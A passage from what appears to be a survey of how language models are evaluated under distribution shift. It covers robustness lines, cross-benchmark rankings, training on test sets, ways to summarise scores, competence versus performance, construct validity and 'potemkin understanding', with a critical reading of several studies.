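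It is harder to know which combinations are new. The networks in the SCAN and CFQ experiments were trained from scratch, so the experimenters knew every combination the networks had seen. Sun and colleagues controlled only the last stage of training. Qwen2.5 had already learned from a large amount of mathematical text, and the greatest common divisor of two polynomials is a standard textbook topic. If the model had solved those problems, it might have been recalling a method for the combined task. Dziri thinks reinforcement learning probably mostly strengthens what a model has already learned in pretraining. She cites an experiment in which Qwen models improved by over 10 points even when the rewards were random or wrong.

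When a test combines familiar skills, failures are easier to interpret than successes. A model may succeed because it can combine the skills or because it has already seen the combination in training. But if it reliably performs each skill separately and fails when a problem needs both, prior exposure to the combination cannot explain the result.

Made-up words help only a little in making sure that a combination is new to a model. "Dax" was once a verb that nobody had seen, but papers about compositional generalisation have since put "dax twice" on the web. Anyone can search the training data of open models such as Olmo 3 for a phrase like this, but a combination of mathematical methods has no fixed wording to search for.

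In arithmetic, counting the possible problems can show that a test problem is probably new to the model. There are about $8\times10^{19}$ ways to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and Olmo 3's pretraining text has about $6\times10^{12}$ tokens, so the model has almost certainly not seen a random multiplication of that size, although it has seen the individual steps and the general method. But small errors can add up over such a long calculation.

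## Whether a result on one shifted test predicts another

Longer problems, unfamiliar rules and new combinations are all distribution shifts, but a tester can try only a few of the shifts a model will meet in use, so it would help to know how well a result on one test predicts results on others. If accuracy on an ordinary i.i.d. test predicted all the other results, as it nearly does for some image tasks, most shifted tests would be unnecessary.

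### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each on new pictures from its training distribution and on pictures from a different distribution, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted test that the line accounts for.

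| Training pictures | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) | A second test set, collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a second test set that Recht and colleagues collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region of the world | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in other places | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for others |
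| CIFAR-10 | The same test pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

The models usually did worse on the shifted pictures, but by an amount predictable from their accuracy on the original ones. Making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same distribution moved it along the line relating the two accuracies. Miller and colleagues studied only images, though they cite similar trends in language processing.

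The lines are straightest after a transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. ($\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.) A simple theoretical case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each picture is a point in $d$ dimensions, normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

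$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier lies on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 90% on the ordinary test scores 81.5% on the shifted one, and one that scores 97% on the ordinary test scores 90.6% on the shifted one.

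This argument holds only if the shift is independent of the models. If a tester knows a model's weakness and picks $\Delta$ to exploit it, the last term is no longer small, and it differs from model to model. HANS resembles this case, because it was designed to expose BERT's word-overlap rule, and BERT models with nearly equal MNLI scores got very different scores on it.

The linear trend can also break down on tests that weren't designed to target a weakness. Miller and colleagues also trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from those hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on samples from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its tissue differently. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation.

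### Effective robustness

A model that lies above the line does better on the shifted test than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this distance *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the ordinary accuracy of model $f$, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ is now the function that gives the line's prediction. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second has higher shifted accuracy but loses far more. If the line predicts 68% for the first and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +7 and −4 points.

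High effective robustness is not always useful, because a change to a model can raise it while lowering accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare a model's shifted accuracy with that of the same model without the change, and call the difference *relative robustness*. Some networks had trained on pictures with tiny, deliberately misleading alterations. On a test that counts a model's worst result across several neighbouring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, which means they were less accurate on that test, on average, than the same networks with ordinary training.

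Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and checked whether robustness to one shift predicts robustness to another. Robustness to artificial changes, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Language tests may have the same problem, since their variants are often written by a program. But the study tested only image models, and swapping a name in a word problem may have little in common with blurring a photograph.

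Training on larger and more varied data was the only change that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. One network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million pictures from Google had −0.23. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), more data from the same distribution does not change effective robustness. CLIP lies well above the line for models trained on ImageNet, but removing sketches and paintings from its training data lowers its accuracy on such pictures while barely changing its accuracy on photographs.

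For a language model, distance from the line is harder to interpret, because nobody outside the company that trained it knows which test is in-distribution. The closest equivalent to ImageNetV2 is GSM1k, the rewritten version of GSM8K. A model that falls short on GSM1k may do so more because its GSM8K score was inflated than because it is weak on the new test.

### When rankings hold and scores do not

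Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which is better. Hardt argues that benchmarks have been good for ranking models, even though scores do not carry over from one data set to another. Popular image models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set of noisy web pictures that is the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

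These comparisons gave every design the same training data. Language models are trained on different and mostly secret data, so a weaker model may have been better prepared for a particular test. To correct for this, Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried a version of this that needs almost no training data. They first trained each model on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, rewarding each attempt that matched the model's most common answer. Before this training, open models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, although both test mathematics. Afterwards, the rankings were much more alike. The rankings on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, which has a similar format, agreed both before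 and after training.

Training models on test questions could overfit them to those questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained the models on half of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost the same on both halves, so overfitting to particular questions is unlikely, but the training may still have changed their mathematical ability.

Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning led the original model by an average of 27% in published results, but the lead almost vanished after every version was given this practice. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. That conclusion doesn't cover all fine-tuning, because a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead. For people who use a model without further training, the scores before practice are closer to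 the performance they will get.

### Seven tests of the same task

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one OOD test predicts success on another. They used natural language inference, the task of MNLI and HANS, because researchers have built many tests for it. They fine-tuned two open model families, Meta's OPT and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or an earlier collection, SNLI, and then tested the models on seven other sets of sentence pairs. The table shows the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

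| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same distribution as training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |
| Mean of the seven OOD tests | 63.9% | 70.2% |

Whether OPT 30B appears to generalise depends on the test. It scores 86.0% on MNLI, but on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, it scores 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. The choice of test also decides which model looks better. OPT leads the other model by 16 points on SciTail and trails it by 20 on PAWS, although the two are within two points of each other on SNLI.

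Plain correlations between tests can hide such differences. As a model learns a task during fine-tuning, its scores on nearly every test of that task rise together, so the tests will seem to agree. Boglioni and colleagues remove this common trend. At each checkpoint $t$ (a saved copy of the model partway through training), they predict the score on OOD test $d$ from the score on the in-domain test, using a fitted curve $f^d$. The residual is the part that the prediction misses:

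$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}\big(s_t^{\text{in}}\big)$$

The *partial correlation* between two OOD tests is the correlation between their residuals:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}\big(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\big)$$

Suppose a checkpoint scores 80% in-domain, and the curves predict 65% on HANS and 60% on PAWS. If it actually scores 70% and 55%, the residuals are +5 and −5. If most checkpoints that score above the prediction on one test score below the prediction on the other, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores rose throughout training. A residual is a form of effective robustness, except that the curve comes from checkpoints of one model instead of from many models.

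Boglioni and colleagues found no stable relationship between results on different out-of-distribution tests. Results on the same two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no consistent difference. They conclude that claims about generalisation need evidence from several out-of-distribution tests.

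That advice seems right, but the scores in the table are better evidence for it than the correlations. The correlations between residuals would also show no stable pattern if in-domain accuracy determined every other score almost exactly, as on the lines for ImageNet, because the residuals would then be mostly noise. A 20-point difference on PAWS between two models with similar SNLI scores is hard to explain as noise, since the reported variation across runs is 4.1 points for OPT and 0.9 for OLMo 2. Other results varied much more. When OLMo 2 32B was trained on MNLI, its SNLI score averaged 81.8% with a reported variation of 24.8 points, so the same model can appear to succeed or fail on the same test depending on the run.

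The study covers a single task, and its models have at most 32 billion parameters and are well behind current ones. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the tests were in the models' pretraining data. Their checks suggest that the models had not memorised the tests outright, but most of the checks were inconclusive. If one model had seen PAWS and the other had not, part of the difference between them would reflect contamination.

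### A curve over transfer distance

Inference tests such as HANS and PAWS differ from the training data in many ways at once, so they have no obvious order. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built ordered tests from 64 programming problems. For each one, they made a series of test problems, removing one more shared attribute at every level. This measures transfer distance from a known training example.

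Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, on the 64 problems with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Longer training tends to raise scores on both the training problems and the new ones, so comparing the final models could favour the method that led to more memorisation. They therefore compared saved checkpoints with about the same score on the training problems, which they call *matched memorisation*. The table shows pass@1 for the checkpoints that solved about 70% of the training problems. In the last column, the model had no extra training, but its prompt included the solved training problem paired with the test problem.

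| Level | Test problem | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Example in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | The training problem, answered in Python | 26% | 69% | 71% | 65% |
| D1 | The same problem, answered in C++ | 24% | 44% | 63% | 57% |
| D2 | The same task, told as a new story | 29% | 29% | 43% | 63% |
| D3 | A different problem that needs the same type of algorithm | 24% | 18% | 32% | 17% |
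| D4 | A recent problem chosen without regard to the training problem | 22% | 20% | 34% | 10% |
| Mean of D1 to D4 | | 25% | 28% | 43% | 37% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score by 43 points on the training problems and by 20 when the model had to write the same solution in C++, but it gave no gain when the task was set in a new story. Reinforcement learning raised the score about as much on the training problems and kept some of the gain at every level of shift, including 12 points on problems that had no deliberate connection to the training set.

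Reinforcement learning has the highest mean and the example in the prompt the second highest, but this order reverses at D2. The example adds 34 points at D2 and takes away 12 at D4, where it doesn't match the problem. Its mean of 37% therefore doesn't help a developer decide whether to use one. Adding an example makes sense for developers who can always find a closely related solved problem, but others would be better off leaving the prompt alone.

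A curve can also show the effect of additional training. As supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training problems from 42% to 69%, accuracy in C++ rose only from 41% to 44%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the training problems from 41% to 71% and accuracy in C++ from 34% to 63%. A tester who had compared only the earliest matched checkpoints might have concluded that supervised fine-tuning transfers better, since it led in C++ by 41% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving hints during reinforcement learning could speed up learning or improve results on close problems while reducing transfer to distant ones.

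"Matched memorisation" is a somewhat misleading name, because a model can also score higher on the training problems by getting better at programming in general. Reinforcement learning's gain at D4 suggests that this happened here, so checkpoints with matched scores may have memorised different amounts.

The levels also differ in difficulty: the average rating is 1706 for the training problems and 2076 for D4. Comparing each score with the model's score before training partly corrects for this. The small number of problems is a more serious limit. With only 64, the standard error of a score near 40% can be as large as 6 points, however many times the model attempts each problem. The 19-point advantage of reinforcement learning at D1 is still fairly secure, but the small losses from supervised fine-tuning at D3 and D4 may be noise. All of the results come from one 4-billion-parameter model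 and one subject in which a program can check every answer.

### Training on the test itself

If unseen questions are a harder test than familiar ones, a model that trains on the test questions should beat one that trains on different questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared the two directly. They call the difference the *Oracle Performance Gap*:

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

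$P_{\text{test}}$ is the test-set accuracy of a model trained on the test set itself, and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the test-set accuracy of a model trained on the benchmark's normal training set. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained with reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on the training set | Trained on the test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
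| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Seeing the test questions in advance made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with another reinforcement learning method, with Llama 3 8B and on other subjects. They conclude that testers can no longer learn enough about generalisation by using new questions from the same source.

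A more favourable possibility is that the gap is small because the model learned a skill from the training set that worked just as well on the test set. The model that trained on the MATH test questions still got 26% of them wrong, so it had not memorised the answers, and its score was not much of an upper bound. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only a signal of whether each attempt was right, which may be too little information for it to store many answers in a short training run.

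The comparison with supervised fine-tuning, where the gaps range from about 5% to 36%, is less informative than it looks because the training had made most of the fine-tuned models worse. Chen and colleagues used models trained on worked solutions for the training-set score. Almost all of the fine-tuned models, including those trained on the test set, scored no higher than the original model. On MATH, for instance, supervised fine-tuning on the test questions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.2%.

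Chen and colleagues also ran three tests with other kinds of question.

For the difficulty test, they trained five models, one on each difficulty level of MATH, and tested all of them on every level. The models' averages were nearly identical, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the model trained on that level beat the average of the other four by 9.1 points, while the same comparison on the easiest level gave a gap of 2.6 points. Training on hard problems transferred well to easy ones, but less well in the other direction. Part of the 9.1 points may come from memorisation, because this test scored each model on its own training problems as well as on the others'.

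The distribution test measured how similar questions were by comparing a language model's numerical representations of them. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points over the same model without this training on the most similar group, gained 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 points on the next three, and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. The 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each group has only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems and could be chance. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that training helped less as the problems became less similar.

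The **counterfactual test** changed a mathematical rule in each problem, for example by putting addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the fall. An answer counted as correct only if the model applied the new rule, which the larger model did in two fifths of the problems. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they call an example in which the model ignored the new order of operations definitive evidence of recitation. The published comparison also omits the models before reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell whether that training made them better or worse at following new rules.

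### How to report several tests

A tester with seven results usually has to summarise them. The mean is the most common choice, but it depends on which tests are in the set. If the tester averages ranks instead of scores, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests, and B beats A on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A comes first. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tests but land between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B stays at 1.67 and moves into first place, even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks with many tasks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that benchmarks with more diverse tasks are necessarily more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

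The *worst case* is the lowest score in the set. For OPT 30B it is 49.7%, on PAWS, and for OLMo 2 32B it is 60.7%, on SciTail. It suits uses where one kind of failure would be serious, because a high score on an easy test cannot make up for a failure elsewhere. Testers can also apply it to single questions, as Taori and colleagues do when they score a picture by the worst of its neighbouring video frames. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to underestimate the model's true worst-case accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of seven tests, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest score will be about 66% on average. A single test with many faulty questions can also determine the result.

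A *profile* gives every score separately, as the levels D0 to D4 do. It keeps the information that a mean or a minimum discards, and readers can weight the scores according to their own needs. However, two profiles may cross, in which case neither model is better on every test. Profiles are easiest to read when the tests have a natural order, such as transfer distance or number of steps. The seven inference tests have no such order, so the shape of their curve would depend on how they were listed.

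An *ability scale* tries to reduce the profile to a number that also predicts results on new questions. The tester rates how demanding each question is, for example by the number of steps it needs, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A common form is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

where $d$ is the demand of the question, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $a$ sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. The model has a 50% chance on questions with $d = \theta$. If $a = 1$, its chance is 88% on questions two units less demanding and 12% on questions two units more demanding. METR's 50% time horizon is a scale of this kind, with human working time as the demand.

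Because the scale accounts for each question's demand, adding easy questions to the test should not raise a model's ability estimate, although it would raise the mean score. But a single scale assumes that the same questions are harder for all models. OPT 30B did much better on SciTail than on PAWS, and OLMo 2 32B did better on PAWS than on SciTail, so no single difficulty ranking of the two tests fits both models. Separate scales for different demands, such as vocabulary and attention to word order, might fit both, but the tester would then be reporting a profile again, this time of abilities instead of tests.

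## What passing or failing shows about understanding

People rarely stop at reporting how well a model did on a set of tests. They go on to conclude that it understands something, or that it doesn't. Let R be the rule that a tester wants to measure, such as the general method for adding numbers. The argument from success has three premises:

1. A model can answer these questions only by applying R, recalling stored answers or using a shortcut.
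2. The model had not stored the answers.
3. No shortcut works on these questions.

So the model has R. The argument from failure has four:

1. A model that has R answers correctly if it can read the task, has the means to answer and gets fair scoring.
2. The model could read the task.
3. It had the means to answer, such as enough room for its output.
4. The scoring was fair.

So the model lacks R. In both arguments the conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premises are hard to establish.

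### When a model passes

If the questions are new, the model probably had not stored the answers, though it may have stored a template that fits them. Ruling out every shortcut is harder, because testers can only check for the ones someone has thought of. A model that adds correctly up to 40 digits and fails beyond that would pass every test that stays within 40 digits. A pass therefore supports, at most, the claim that the model follows R within the range tested.

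The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that no amount of correct behaviour could prove that a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side replies sensibly. Each time a person types a message, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next reply. It could handle reworded problems, unfamiliar rules and new combinations, as long as they fit into the hour. Block says that it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

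One objection is that any machine owes its abilities to its makers. Block replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, whereas this one only repeats what others worked out. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he can play. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example doesn't establish that inner processes matter.

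Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. By Claude Shannon's estimate, English carries about one bit of information per character, so an exchange of 1,000 characters has roughly $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, plausible versions. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block's example still shows that correct answers can never guarantee R, because the machine only has to be logically possible. But a real model has limited memory, so a tester can rule out that it has stored every answer by drawing questions from a large enough set, such as multiplications of ten-digit numbers. The more realistic worry is that the model uses a patchwork of partial rules that together cover the test, which limited memory doesn't rule out.

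### When a model fails

The argument from failure does not account for the difference between what a system knows, its *competence*, and what it does on a given occasion, its *performance*. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction. For example, English speakers lose track of sentences with many nested clauses because their memory is limited, not because they don't know the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines, mainly image classifiers.

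He borrows his method from research on infants and animals, where psychologists look for whatever might be preventing success, remove it and test again. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so when they drop their toys, the cause is probably poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. Sometimes the failure remains after the obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language.

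Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, machine limits on people, and adapting the task to each. Researchers have followed the same logic in several experiments with language models, for example by checking that GPT-4 understood what base 9 is, or by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time.

A test can also depend on knowledge that the tester takes for granted. In a standard test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the correct answer is that a person who can't see inside will expect chocolate. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes, such as making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that tests of this ability that are valid for people may not be valid for language models. It also reports evidence that many errors come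 from gaps in a model's picture of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A model that doesn't work out that people can see into a transparent bag will give the wrong answer even if it reasons correctly about beliefs.

Excusing every failure as a performance problem is a mistake, because then no result could show that a model lacks R. This defence is convincing only when someone names the obstacle, removes it and finds that the model succeeds. The opposite mistake is to judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence, as if people never made errors. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation".

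Neither argument is conclusive, so it helps to treat a test result as evidence that changes the probability that the model has R. Suppose a tester initially puts that probability at 50%. The table uses invented pass rates for two tests.

| Test | Pass rate with R | Pass rate without R | Chance of R after a pass | Chance of R after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
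| Altered questions that block shortcuts | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

The altered questions make a pass stronger evidence that a model has R. But they are also harder for a model that does have R, so a fail is weaker evidence that a model lacks it. To learn from both outcomes, a tester has to block shortcuts without making the task much harder to carry out.

### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers try to measure traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Validity falls when leaks or shortcuts raise scores, or when irrelevant demands, such as a strict answer format, lower them.

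*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews how benchmark designers deal with this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

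| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses exact matching for at least part of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses a complete real-world task | Under 10% |

Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions concern abilities whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. They also found that many benchmarks took their questions from data that was easy to get. Their example of the risk is the AIME competition, which doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

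The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely cited.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example, judging it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning. Its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score doesn't separate these skills. A score can therefore support a narrow claim about performance without supporting a broader one about reasoning.

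### Potemkin understanding

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumes models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. An exam can include only a few of the countless possible questions about a concept. That is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. A model might misunderstand in ways that no exam writer has anticipated.

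The formal version starts with $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f$ that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct one. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of strings $S$ for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

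A person who gets every string in the keystone $S$ right therefore understands the concept. The same test is valid for models if they can misunderstand only in the ways people do. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets every string in $S$ right but $f\neq f^*$. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly hid the lack of a real village.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts in three ways:

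- In classification, they decided whether an example fits the concept.
- In generation, they wrote an example under extra constraints.
- In editing, they changed a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

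The table shows how often models were wrong about concepts they had defined correctly. The paper doubles its classification rates so that guessing would give 100%. The table reverses this doubling to show the share of classification answers that were wrong.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
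| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, and later to judge them. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so in 2% or less. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since DeepSeek-R1 still got half of the edits wrong.

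### Objections to the experiment

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found only modest improvements on further questions. But their measure was demanding, since a model had to get all ten further questions right, and a model with 90% accuracy on independent questions would do so only 35% of the time.

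The post also points out the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would supposedly not make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. This is the most serious gap, because the argument depends on a difference between people and models. The post's criticism of the doubled rates is fair for classification, but its corrected table also halves the rates for generation and editing, which the paper had not doubled.

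Some tasks required more than understanding the concept. In game theory, models had to invent games with particular payoffs or probabilities, and two of the seven models failed every time, though each had at most nine attempts. One of the possible constraints is impossible to satisfy, because it requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, and in a symmetric game both players have the same possible payoffs. This affects at most one of the 32 generation tasks per model, so it changes the totals little. The editing average is skewed more, because about 80% of its judgements come from game theory. Weighting the three subjects equally would lower Claude's error rate from 29% to 21%.

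These objections make the exact rates doubtful, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 94% correct definitions and so many errors in applying them. Later studies have found similar gaps in other subjects. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) used SimpleToM, a collection of short stories about what people know. In a typical story, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. The model has to say whether she knows about the mould, and then whether she will pay or complain. A Llama model recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but applied them correctly only 27.5% of the time. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and some interventions recovered part of the lost accuracy. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the test, and some of it reflects performance rather than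 a lack of underlying ability.

A model can also follow a correct strategy without describing it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested small models on a game in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases and almost never carried one out. Under one condition, GPT-5-mini described and carried out correct strategies equally often, at 25.9% each. The paper concludes that the gap between describing and acting had closed, but its table still lists a gap of 14.8%. The figures are consistent if the table counts cases where the model described a correct strategy without following it. The model must then also have followed a correct strategy about as often without describing it.

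### All-or-nothing, by degrees, or not at all

Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding as $f=f^*$ for every string, so one wrong label is enough to fail. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody understands haiku, because everyone sometimes miscounts syllables. The framework avoids this problem only if $f$ represents a person's competence and ignores slips. Models should then get the same allowance, but the experiment counts every wrong answer against them.

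The philosopher Catherine Elgin (2007) holds that understanding comes in degrees. In her example, a child believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, the child is wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But the child understands more about evolution than someone who denies that humans evolved. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply a related idea to language models, distinguishing levels of understanding that run from forming a concept, through tracking facts about the world, to finding a compact principle that connects many facts. These views fit the mixed results better, but they need a scale. It isn't obvious whether a model that defines a concept perfectly and applies it correctly 70% of the time understands more than one that applies it correctly 80% of the time but can't define it.

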